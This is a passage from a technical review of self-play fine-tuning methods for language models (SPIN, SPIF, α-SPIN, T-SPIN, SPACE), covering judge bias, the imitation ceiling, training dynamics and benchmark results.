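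The judge is a more serious problem in both studies. In each, one GPT model wrote the dataset responses, rated the candidates, judged the final comparisons and served as an opponent. All three rules trained the policy on that model's responses, but only the restrictive and full rules also trained it on that model's ratings. If GPT-4o has consistent biases that people don't share, a policy trained on its ratings will do better when GPT-4o is the judge than an equally good SPIN-trained policy. Neither study used human judges to compare the results.

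One experiment in the repeat used different models as annotator and judge. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rated the candidates in place of GPT-4o, and the 8-billion-parameter model still rose from 31.71% to 40.13%, 62% of the gain from GPT-4o's ratings. Ratings therefore seem to help even when they come from a model other than the judge, and a developer can use an open model to produce them. However, the researchers did not record which model wrote the dataset responses in that run, and they did not test the other rules with the same annotator.

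Rosset and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues also left out an important step of the original SPIN, in which Chen and colleagues first trained the model on the dataset responses. Without this step, their models could lower the loss by learning to recognise GPT-4's style, which was probably the problem in the experiments of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues.

This suggests a second reason the full rule might do better. Under the restrictive rule, the annotator has approved every label, but the chosen response always comes from GPT-4, so the policy can separate the pairs by style alone. When the policy's own samples can also win, style no longer predicts the winner, and the policy has to learn something closer to what the annotator values. The preset ranking would then have two faults, since some of its labels are wrong and all of them can be predicted from style. Running SFT on the dataset responses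 first would reduce the second fault but not the first, so both studies may underestimate SPIN as Chen and colleagues designed it.

### When the dataset response stays ahead

The ratings in the repeat followed the same course as in the original. Before training, Llama's own samples averaged 3.28 points, compared with 4.86 for the dataset responses from GPT-4o. After one iteration the averages were 4.43 and 4.42, and after two Llama's samples led by 0.26 points. In the third iteration, Llama's samples beat the dataset response in 7,602 of the selected pairs and lost in 6,057.

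Tsai and colleagues warn against concluding that the model had overtaken GPT-4o. The model had five samples for every dataset response, and its samples needed a smaller margin to win. The dataset response always came last in the list shown to the annotator, which could have affected its rating. The average rating of the dataset responses also fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over the three iterations, and it had fallen in the original study too. In the final test, the best Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, which is too close to tell the two models apart. This still undermines the preset ranking, which requires the dataset response to be better.

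Tsai and colleagues got a different result when they applied the full method to a weaker model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. Its own samples averaged 3.48 points at the start, against 5.03 for the dataset responses. After two iterations its samples were still behind, averaging 4.13 against 4.66. Among the pairs selected in the third iteration, the dataset response beat the model's sample 6,268 times and lost 2,581 times, even though the margin rule favoured the model's samples. For this model, the preset ranking would still have been right in most of the clear cases.

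Both comparisons of the three rules used a model whose responses were as good as the dataset responses after one iteration, which is when the preset ranking should do worst. Tsai and colleagues did not compare the rules on Mistral, where the preset ranking had a better chance of matching the other two.

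## The 2026 imitation-learning analysis: what self-play fine-tuning can reach

SPIN can improve a model only while the dataset responses are better than the model's own. In February 2026, Li and colleagues examined this limit by treating SPIN as adversarial imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert while a critic is trained to tell the two apart. GAIL, which APO resembles, is one such method. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) had already found that SPIN coincides with a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Li and colleagues asked which measure of distance from the expert each version of SPIN reduces.

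### Two measures of distance

The expert is whoever wrote the dataset responses, so its distribution is $p_{\text{data}}$. Two common measures of the distance between distributions $p$ and $q$ are total variation and the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_y|p(y)-q(y)|,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

In the earlier example, the expert writes $a$ and $b$ half the time each, and the policy writes them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The total variation distance is 0.3, the amount of probability the policy would have to move from $a$ to $b$ to match the expert. The KL divergence from expert to policy is $0.5\log(0.5/0.8)+0.5\log(0.5/0.2)\approx0.223$.

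The two measures differ most when the policy almost never writes something the expert often writes. If the policy's probability for $b$ drops to 0.001, total variation rises only to 0.499, while the KL divergence rises to 2.76 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

### The linear loss and total variation

Li and colleagues write the contest between critic and policy as

$$\max_r\;\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[h\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\big)-\psi(r)\Big]$$

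Here $r$ is the critic's score, $h$ is an increasing function and $\psi$ is a penalty on the critic. The analysis assumes that the language model can reproduce the expert's distribution exactly and that the critic can represent the correct reward.

SPIN with a linear loss corresponds to $h(t)=t$ and a penalty that restricts scores to between $-R$ and $R$. The best critic then gives $R$ to every response that the expert writes more often than the policy, and $-R$ to every response it writes less often. The gap between their average scores is $R\sum_y|p_{\text{data}}(y)-\pi(y)|$, which is $2R$ times the total variation distance, so minimising the gap also minimises that distance. In the example with $R=1$, the critic scores $a$ at −1 and $b$ at 1. The expert's average score is 0 and the policy's is −0.6, so the gap is 0.6, twice the total variation distance of 0.3.

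SPIN doesn't limit the scores, so $R$ can be arbitrarily large. The result also doesn't guarantee that alternating between critic and policy reaches the minimum. With $R=1$ and $\beta=1$, each policy update changes the log-odds of $a$ against $b$ by 2, however small the remaining gap is. In the example, the probability of $a$ would alternate forever between 0.8 and 0.35.

Li and colleagues prove convergence for a damped version, which keeps each critic close to the previous one and uses a larger $\beta$ when more iterations are planned. They measure progress by the duality gap, which is zero when neither player can do better by changing strategy. After $K$ iterations, the gap is at most proportional to $R^2/\sqrt{K}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. The proof shows that each player's total loss, compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, grows no faster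 than $\sqrt{K}$, so the average loss per iteration shrinks.

The researchers acknowledge that this guarantee covers the average of all the policies, whereas developers keep the last one. The guarantee is also not useful for ordinary SPIN, which has no finite $R$.

### The logistic loss and the KL divergence

For the logistic loss that the SPIN experiments used, the argument starts from the update rule that Chen and colleagues derived. With $\alpha=1/\beta$, the rule is

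$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\,p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_t)+\log Z(x)$$

When $\beta\ge1$, the function $t^{\alpha}$ is concave, so $Z(x)$ is at most 1 by Jensen's inequality. Its logarithm is therefore zero or negative, which proves the earlier bound that each iteration multiplies the divergence by at most $1-1/\beta$. In the example with $\beta=2$, the bound is half of 0.223, or 0.112. The exact update brings the divergence down to 0.059.

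This shows that the KL divergence shrinks from one iteration to the next, but not that SPIN's loss is a KL divergence. Total variation shrinks in the example too, from 0.3 to 0.167. The min-max formula doesn't produce a KL divergence either. It applies $h$ to the average gap, so with bounded scores any increasing $h$ leads to the same best critic and hence to total variation. Chen and colleagues had worked out that the lowest possible value of the logistic loss is $\log 2$ minus a Jensen-Shannon divergence between the pairs as labelled and the same pairs with the labels swapped. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a bounded and symmetric relative of the KL divergence.

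Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IRIS* that SFT minimises the same KL divergence directly. In theory, then, SPIN and SFT have the same optimum.

### A version with bounded scores

Because their bound grows with $R^2$, Li and colleagues looked for a critic whose scores stay small. They replaced the hard limit with a penalty on the average squared score, weighted by a constant $c$. The best critic's score becomes

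$$r^*(x,y)=\frac1c\cdot\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. The policy then minimises a form of $\chi^2$ divergence, which is based on squared differences in probability. Their algorithm, self-play imitation finetuning (SPIF), trains the language model with the loss

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\big(s-\tfrac1c\big)^2\Big]+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Big[\big(s+\tfrac1c\big)^2\Big]+\frac{\zeta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_t}\Big)^2\Big],\qquad s=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_t}$$

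The first two terms pull the scores of dataset responses towards $1/c$ and the scores of the model's own samples towards $-1/c$. The third term discourages large changes in probability.

The published settings make the third term more important than the theory suggests. With $c=2$ and $\beta=0.001$, a dataset response reaches its target score of 0.5 only if its log-probability rises by 500, which is impossible for a response that starts at, say, −200. The third term, with $\zeta=0.001$, balances the pull towards the target once the log-probability has risen by about 1. Removing that term lowered the scores on four benchmarks by 0.04 to 1.87 points.

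Li and colleagues tested SPIF on three models with 50,000 UltraChat examples and five random seeds. The table gives the average score across ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande after three iterations. SPACE, another revision of SPIN, scores dataset responses and the model's own samples separately.

| Model | Before training | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 65.70 | 66.67 |
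| Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 | 64.81 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 | 73.62 | 74.02 |

SPIF beat SFT by 0.7 to 1.8 points, while SPIN scored almost the same as SFT. The differences were larger in mathematics. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 36.9% after SFT, 39.1% after SPIN and 40.4% after SPIF, and Qwen3-4B scored 85.7%, 86.3% and 88.6%.

The researchers also report that SPIF's rewards are much smaller than SPIN's and its gradient is steadier. The norm of SPIN's gradient began near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001, whereas SPIF's mostly stayed between 10 and 100. The difference in rewards is less informative because SPIN's recommended $\beta$ is 0.1 for most iterations, a hundred times SPIF's, so the same change in probability produces a reward a hundred times as large for SPIN.

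### The ceiling argument

Li and colleagues conclude that the imitation target limits what these methods can achieve, however many rounds of self-play are run. If every iteration moves the policy closer to a fixed distribution, the process ends when the policy matches that distribution, and the policy is then as good as the dataset.

Chen and colleagues had conceded this in 2024, writing that a fixed target distribution "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model. They proposed using a changing target to exceed that ceiling, perhaps even to reach a superhuman level. Liao and colleagues also list the fixed target as a limitation of all existing self-play methods, including their own.

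The conclusion is hard to dispute under its assumptions, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular model has reached the ceiling. Li and colleagues ran SPIF for six iterations on Qwen3-4B and found that scores levelled off after the third, which they took as consistent with their theory. An experiment by Liao and colleagues suggests another cause for such a plateau. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with several self-play methods on the same 50,000 UltraChat examples. Averaged over ten benchmarks, SPIN peaked at 41.17, SPACE and SPIF at 42.40, T-SPIN (which also trains on older samples) at 43.56, and their own method, IRIS, at 44.57. All five methods had the same target, so at least four stopped improving, or ran out of iterations, below the ceiling it set. SFT on the full 200,000 examples scored 41.99, above SPIN's best.

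With the smaller values of $\beta$ that developers use, an exact iteration can overshoot the dataset's distribution, which could even lift the model above the ceiling temporarily. Suppose good responses make up 60% of the dataset and 40% of the model's output. One exact iteration with $\beta=0.5$ raises the model's share to 77%, because the update exaggerates whatever distinguishes the dataset from the model. The next iteration would undo the gain, so a developer would have to stop in time. Overshooting would also amplify any faults that are more common in the dataset than in the model's output. *Inverse-RLignment*, by Sun and van der Schaar, describes a more deliberate version of this idea from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a developer with an explicit reward model can extrapolate the reward beyond the demonstrations instead of only matching them.

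### Whose ceiling, and on what?

The ceiling depends on who wrote the dataset. In the original SPIN experiments, it was ChatGPT's level on the UltraChat prompts. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models from 2025 on the same 2023 dataset. Qwen3-14B gained 1.1 points from SPIF, compared with 3.4 for Qwen3-4B. The stronger model may have gained less because it started closer to its target, though high scores also leave less room for improvement.

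The ceiling matters little for a model far below its target. Such a model may not even reach it, because it lacks the expert's knowledge. The theory excludes this case by assuming that the model can match the expert exactly. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the dataset response to a question about sweets in Jaipur recommends a single shop, gives its location and says that it has traded for over 300 years. Before training, the model recommended a market area. After one iteration, it reproduced the form of the dataset response but not its content, naming a different shop with a street corner and over 100 years of trading. The ceiling can matter almost immediately for a model that starts close to the expert. Llama's samples, for example, drew level with GPT-4o's responses after one iteration of Direct Nash Optimization.

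Even a perfect match to the dataset's responses would not determine the model's benchmark scores. The theory covers the dataset's prompts, and a model can match ChatGPT's chat responses on those without matching its skill at unrelated mathematics problems. Scores also depend on how the developer draws answers from the model. Suppose the writers of a dataset answer a question correctly 60% of the time and spread their errors over many different answers. A model that matches them is right 60% of the time when it samples, but always right when it gives its most probable answer. If most of the writers share a mistake, giving the most probable answer makes the model always wrong.

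Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found such an effect in chess. A model they trained to imitate the moves in game transcripts sometimes played better than every player in the dataset. They proved that low-temperature sampling, which makes the most likely moves even more likely, can produce this result. The choice of answer can matter as much in mathematics. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, raised Llama-2-70B-Chat from 55.6% to 70.7% on GSM8K without any training, by taking the most common answer among 32 samples. Such methods raise the score that a given distribution can produce, but the distribution and the method together determine that score.

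### What a changing target requires

Replacing the dataset responses with the model's latest samples would change the target at every iteration, but it would not improve the model. Both responses in each pair would come from the same distribution, and by SPIN's fixed-point theorem the best update would leave the model unchanged. The target has to move towards better responses, which requires some way to identify them.

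Training with a preference annotator is not limited by the average quality of a dataset. Li and colleagues extend their analysis to iterative DPO and claim that it, too, approaches a fixed distribution, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. Their proof assumes that no distribution has a higher average reward, but a policy that always gives the best response does. Take two responses with rewards 1 and 0, a policy that starts at 50/50, and $\beta=1$. One exact iteration raises the probability of the better response to 73%, where it should stay if the claim were true, but a second raises it to 88%. Repeated training therefore continues towards the response that the annotator likes best, within limits set by the annotator's judgement and the model's ability.

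An answer key can replace the annotator when a program can check the result. Pang and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, and paired solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that didn't. They added the human-written solution to the possible winners so every problem had at least one winner. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO plus an SFT term on the winner, then repeated the process with the new model.

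Accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four iterations. SFT on the human-written solutions reached only 63.5%. The model therefore learned far more from contrasting its own correct solutions with its mistakes than from imitating the human-written ones. But the gains shrank with each iteration, from 17.5 points to 0.5, although the winning solutions changed every time. Pang and colleagues see this as a sign of an upper limit, particularly because they reused the same problems throughout.

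## Three changes to the training that aim to keep later iterations stable

The ceiling set by the dataset explains why self-play fine-tuning eventually stops improving a model, but not why further iterations should make it worse. SPIN's average score rose in all four iterations run by Chen and colleagues. But when Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran SPIN for five iterations from the same 7-billion-parameter model in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, its average over ten tests peaked at 41.14 in the third iteration and fell to 40.62 by the fifth. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a similar peak and decline in *SPACE*. The two papers come largely from the same team but propose different remedies.

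Differences in training may partly explain the disagreement with Chen and colleagues, who kept the previous iteration's pairs, lowered the learning rate and eventually raised $\beta$. In the experiments of *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, the latest model generated all 50,000 self-play samples for each iteration.

### The vanishing gap

SPIN's loss depends on the gap between the implicit rewards of the dataset response $y$ and the model's own sample $y'$. If the two responses are identical, their rewards cancel and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$ for every policy. Both papers attribute SPIN's instability to this case. They argue that as the model's samples approach the dataset responses, the loss becomes constant, so every policy minimises it and training no longer constrains the model.

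A model's output can match the dataset response exactly. One prompt in *SPACE* contains a news story about the singer Liam Payne and asks which song he dedicated to his grandfather. After three iterations of the paper's method, the model's one-sentence answer was word for word the same as the dataset response.

However, the argument doesn't fully explain the decline. It assumes that the two responses in each pair are identical, but two sources with the same distribution can still give different responses to the same prompt. SPIN's fixed-point theorem covers this case, in which the average loss does favour leaving the policy unchanged. Long answers to open-ended prompts will almost never match exactly, and a pair that does match has no gradient, so it doesn't change the model.

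Noise is a more likely cause. At the start of an iteration all margins are zero, so every pair has the same influence on training, however close its two responses are in quality. In early iterations, many pairs push the model in a common direction, for instance away from invented statistics. Once the model has learned these shared corrections, the common direction shrinks towards zero. The two responses in each pair still differ in wording, and the loss still falls when the model separates them, so the update mostly reflects incidental differences in phrasing. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it doesn't require identical responses, and it would make a lower learning rate in later iterations a sensible precaution.

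### A wider reward gap with a lower probability

The loss can also improve while the dataset response becomes less probable. Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and that one iteration changes the log-probabilities of two responses as follows:

| | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset response | −120 | −125 | −0.5 |
| Own sample | −80 | −100 | −2.0 |

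The reward margin grows from 0 to 1.5 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.201, yet the dataset response becomes about 148 times less probable. It also remains far less probable than the model's own sample. Its reward is still higher because the reward measures only how much a response's probability has changed since the last iteration.

Wang and colleagues observed both effects. During SPIN's first iteration, the rewards of the dataset responses and of the model's own samples both fell, and the margin grew only because the samples' rewards fell faster. In the second iteration of another run, the dataset response had the higher reward but the lower probability in nearly half the pairs.

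The falling reward is the more worrying result, since SPIN is supposed to make dataset responses more likely. The figure of nearly half is harder to interpret, because even if the policy matched the dataset perfectly, the dataset response would be the less probable one in about half of the pairs. A perfect match would also make the averages equal, but dataset responses were on average more probable than the model's own samples in the first iteration and less probable in the second and third. The model had apparently come to favour text that was more predictable than the dataset's.

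### Why own samples make safer rejected responses

When both responses in a pair lose probability, some other text must gain it. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, worked out which text gains it by tracing how a single training step changes a model's predictions.

A language model turns a list of scores, one for each possible token, into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A step that penalises one token lowers that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most probable of the other tokens therefore gets the largest boost. The table shows a step of size 1 for a model with three possible tokens.

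| Token | Before | After penalising C | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.6% | 58.1% |
| B | 25% | 18.3% | 36.0% |
| C | 5% | 1.1% | 5.9% |

Penalising the unlikely token C raises the probability of the most likely token, A, and lowers that of B, even though B was not penalised. Ren calls this the squeezing effect. Penalising A instead spreads probability over the other tokens.

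In DPO and SPIN, the upward push on the chosen response can offset this effect, but only up to and including the first token where the two responses differ, because after that the model predicts their tokens in different contexts. The upward push is also local, whereas the squeezing from thousands of other rejected responses accumulates across the dataset and can eventually outweigh it, making chosen responses less probable too.

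Ren tested this on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using DPO on fixed preference pairs. With prolonged training, the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell, while the probability of a sequence built from the model's most probable token at each position kept rising. Models in this state tend to repeat themselves.

In a further experiment, Ren first fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected text was no longer unlikely when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's responses to those of a model first fine-tuned only on the chosen responses in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. Before DPO, both judges had slightly preferred the model fine-tuned only on the chosen responses. The squeezing effect offers a reason why training a model to write worse responses, surprisingly, helps. *Learning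 Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise found, in models that handle images and text, that squeezing arises when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one that already has a low probability under the model.

SPIN's rejected responses come from the model itself, so they consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability. Penalising them shifts probability to alternatives, whereas penalising text from an unrelated model would make the model's already likely tokens even more likely. Using the model's own responses protects only partially against this effect, since rewards still fall in SPIN's first iteration. The protection also weakens during an iteration, because training makes the same stored samples less and less probable.

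### α-SPIN: older opponents and an anchor to the initial model

Alami and colleagues tried to stabilise SPIN by changing which models generate the rejected responses and which model serves as the reference. They noticed that SPIN's official code differs from the published algorithm, in which the latest model generates every rejected response. The code also keeps the previous iteration's pairs, so half of the rejected responses come from the latest model and half from its predecessor.

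Their method, α-SPIN, also discourages the policy from drifting away from the initial model $\pi_0$. SPIN's objective has a KL penalty towards the latest model $\pi_t$. α-SPIN splits this penalty between the two models, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi-\alpha\log\pi_t-(1-\alpha)\log\pi_0\big]$$

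The last two terms are the logarithm of a product of powers. Dividing that product by a normaliser gives a single distribution, the geometric mixture of the two models:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

The split penalty equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\log Z(x)$, and $\log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy. The extra penalty therefore only changes the reference model in SPIN's loss. As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels between the two responses in a pair, so training needs only the probabilities from two frozen models.

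A geometric mixture averages log-odds. If the initial model wrote responses $a$ and $b$ with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the latest model writes each half the time, then $\alpha=0.5$ gives a reference of 0.667 and 0.333. With $\alpha=0.95$ the reference is 0.517 and 0.483. The anchor has a drawback if the dataset is also split 50/50. The latest model already matches the data, but the loss is now lowest at the reference, so the next update would move the policy slightly back towards the initial model.

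α-SPIN can also draw rejected responses from more than two models. At the extreme, it uses the average of all the models that earlier iterations produced. This is fictitious play, a method from game theory that dates from 1951, in which a player responds to the average of an opponent's past strategies. In the fourth iteration, for example, each of the three earlier iterations' models writes a third of the rejected responses.

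Older samples should help the model avoid returning to faults it has already corrected. The preset ranking is also more likely to be correct for them, since earlier models usually write worse responses. But according to Ren, using them as rejected responses is riskier, because the current model may already assign them low probability. Whether they help overall has to be tested.

Alami and colleagues tested this on gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, using the UltraChat data. They trained only a small set of added parameters. With $\alpha$ below 0.8 the model stayed too close to its starting point to improve much, so they used 0.95. The table gives average scores on the six Open LLM Leaderboard tests. Both versions use the mixed reference.

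| Source of rejected responses | First iteration | Second iteration | Third iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model only | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
| Last two models | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

In the first iteration only the initial model exists, so the two versions are the same. Their GSM8K scores still differed by 1.1 points, which gives an idea of the noise in a single test. By the third iteration, the average score of the version with two models was 0.9 points higher, and GSM8K accounted for more than half of that lead. With only the latest model's samples, the average barely moved after the first iteration, so the anchor alone was evidently not enough to keep improving the model, and the older samples were needed too.

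The evidence for the anchor itself comes from MT-Bench, where α-SPIN did better than SPIN on humanities and science questions and about the same on mathematics, coding and extracting information. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so these differences could easily be chance. When combined with the anchor, fictitious play brought small gains in writing, humanities and science and a small loss in reasoning; its gains were more noticeable without the anchor. The leaderboard runs were also too short to show whether α-SPIN prevents a late decline, since SPIN's average did not peak until the third iteration in three of the four longer runs in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* and *SPACE*.

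DPO's derivation suggests that the rejected responses should come from the reference model, which here is a geometric mixture of two language models. Sampling from this mixture is difficult because its normaliser is computed over whole responses, so mixing the two models token by token gives a different distribution. To follow the derivation more closely, the researchers trained a separate sampler with generative flow networks, a technique for drawing samples in proportion to a given score. Performance fell from the second iteration, and they concluded that the sampler's training needed more work.

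α-SPIN leaves the preset ranking as it was. The dataset response still wins every pair, and only the authors of the losing responses and the reference model change.

### T-SPIN: a third response from the initial model

Triplet-based self-play fine-tuning (T-SPIN), which Wang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses the initial model in a different way. Before training, the initial model writes one response $y_0$ to each prompt. Every later iteration then trains on three responses: the dataset response $y$, the latest model's sample $y'$, and $y_0$. The loss is

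$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(s(y)-s(y')\big)+\gamma\,\ell\big(s(y')-s(y_0)\big)\Big],\qquad s(y)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\ell$ is the logistic loss. The first term ranks the dataset response above the latest sample. The second, with weight $\gamma$, ranks the latest sample above the initial model's. If $y'$ becomes identical to $y$, the first term is constant, but the second still depends on the policy. The researchers set $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, except in the first iteration, where $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model and $\gamma$ is zero.

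The score $s$ contains no reference model. In SPIN, the opponent maximises its score minus a KL penalty towards its previous version, and that penalty puts $\pi_t$ into the reward. T-SPIN replaces the penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is highest when probability is spread evenly:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[s(y)\big]+\beta H(\pi)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(y\mid x)\propto e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

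With $s=\beta\log\pi_\theta$, the right-hand side is $\pi_\theta$. As in SPIN, the trained model is already its own best opponent, so no separate update is necessary. The researchers estimate that memory use hardly changes, because the third response needs about as much memory as removing the reference model frees.

Without a reference model, the loss compares the responses' actual probabilities. In the earlier example, where the dataset response had log-probabilities of −120 and then −125, SPIN's loss fell from 0.693 to 0.201. The first term of T-SPIN's loss would fall only from 40 to 25, because the dataset response is still much less probable than the model's own sample. T-SPIN's first term therefore trains the model almost entirely on pairs where the dataset response is the less probable one. In the experiments, dataset responses stayed more probable than the model's own samples on average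 in every iteration examined. But the loss still depends only on differences, so it doesn't prevent both probabilities from falling together.

Removing the reference has a theoretical drawback that the paper does not discuss. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution, in which every response is equally likely. Suppose the dataset contains $a$ 80% of the time and $b$ 20% of the time, and the policy matches it exactly. Each response is then as likely to win a pair as to lose it. SPIN's margin is zero for an unchanged policy, which gives the lowest possible loss. T-SPIN's margin between $a$ and $b$ is $\log 4\approx1.39$, and the first term of its loss averages 0.916 over the pairs in which the responses differ. A 50/50 policy would lower this average to 0.693, even though it no longer matches the dataset.

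The second term only partly corrects this. If the initial model wrote each response half the time, the full loss with $\gamma=0.1$ would be lowest when the policy wrote $a$ about 54% of the time. T-SPIN therefore lacks SPIN's guarantee that a policy matching the dataset will keep matching it. In practice, training stops far from the exact minimum, so this need not affect the results.

The researchers tested T-SPIN on zephyr-7b-sft-full, the starting model in the original SPIN experiments, and on Mistral-7B, which had not been through SFT. They used 50,000 UltraChat examples for the self-play methods and all 200,000 for SFT. The table gives averages over ten tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

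| Model and method | Start | 1st iteration | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN without $y_0$ | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Mistral-7B, T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |

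SFT scored 42.01 on Zephyr and 44.17 on Mistral. T-SPIN scored higher with a quarter of the data, and its average rose in every iteration on both models.

Two tests account for 88% of the gain. On Zephyr, the GSM8K score rose from 25.85% to 40.67%, and the score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count, rose from 2.76% to 31.08%. A score of 2.76% is very low for a model already fine-tuned on conversations, so some of the gain may reflect learning to respond to the test's prompt format. During SPIN's decline, between its third and fifth iterations, its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by 4.2 points, while its IFEval score rose by 8.4.

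The run without $y_0$ shows that the initial model's responses help, but not for the reason the researchers give. Most of the benefit appeared in the second iteration, when the extra term first took effect and the score was 42.56 with it and 39.45 without. Zephyr had gained barely a point after one round of training, so the gap between its samples and the dataset responses can hardly have vanished. The run without $y_0$ also kept improving slowly to the end instead of collapsing. The extra term may instead work by continuing to penalise the initial model's faults, much as the older samples do in α-SPIN. A version of SPIN that simply paired the dataset responses with $y_0$ as well as $y'$ would have tested this.

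Removing the reference model also helped. The researchers trained a version that used all three responses but kept SPIN's log ratios as scores, and it did worse in every iteration.

T-SPIN keeps the preset ranking of $y$ above $y'$ and adds a second, $y'$ above $y_0$, so the model's own sample can now be the preferred response, though only over an older sample. Nobody checks either ranking. The added one should be right more often than not while training is improving the model, but if an iteration makes the model worse, the loss will reinforce the change.

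### SPACE: classifying responses one at a time

Self-play via noise contrastive estimation (SPACE) uses no gaps in its loss, unlike T-SPIN, which adds another. Noise contrastive estimation learns a distribution by training a classifier to distinguish its samples from those of a known distribution. In SPACE, the dataset provides samples from the distribution to learn, and the latest model is the known distribution.

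Suppose a developer mixes dataset responses with own samples, using $\mu$ own samples for each dataset response, and draws one response at random. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it came from the dataset is

$$P(\text{dataset}\mid y)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)+\mu\,\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

With $\mu=1$, this is the best possible discriminator in a generative adversarial network. Nobody can compute $p_{\text{data}}$, so SPACE puts the trainable policy in its place. Dividing through by $\pi_\theta$ gives

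$$P_\theta(\text{dataset}\mid y)=\frac{1}{1+\mu e^{-r(y)}},\qquad r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

The policy has become a classifier, and the developer trains it like any other, by making the correct labels probable. For $\mu=1$ the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log\sigma(r(y))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[\log\sigma(-r(y'))\big]$$

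SPIN applies one logistic loss to the difference between two rewards. SPACE applies a separate logistic loss to each reward, so a dataset response has to become more probable in absolute terms. In the earlier example, the log ratios were −5 for the dataset response and −20 for the model's own sample. SPACE's loss would rise from 1.39 to 5.01, whereas SPIN's loss fell.

SPACE also differs from SPIN when the two responses are identical, as in the answer about Liam Payne. SPACE's loss for that pair is $-\log\sigma(r)-\log\sigma(-r)$, which is lowest at $r=0$, so it pulls the response's probability back to its previous value. SPIN's loss for the same pair would not depend on that probability.

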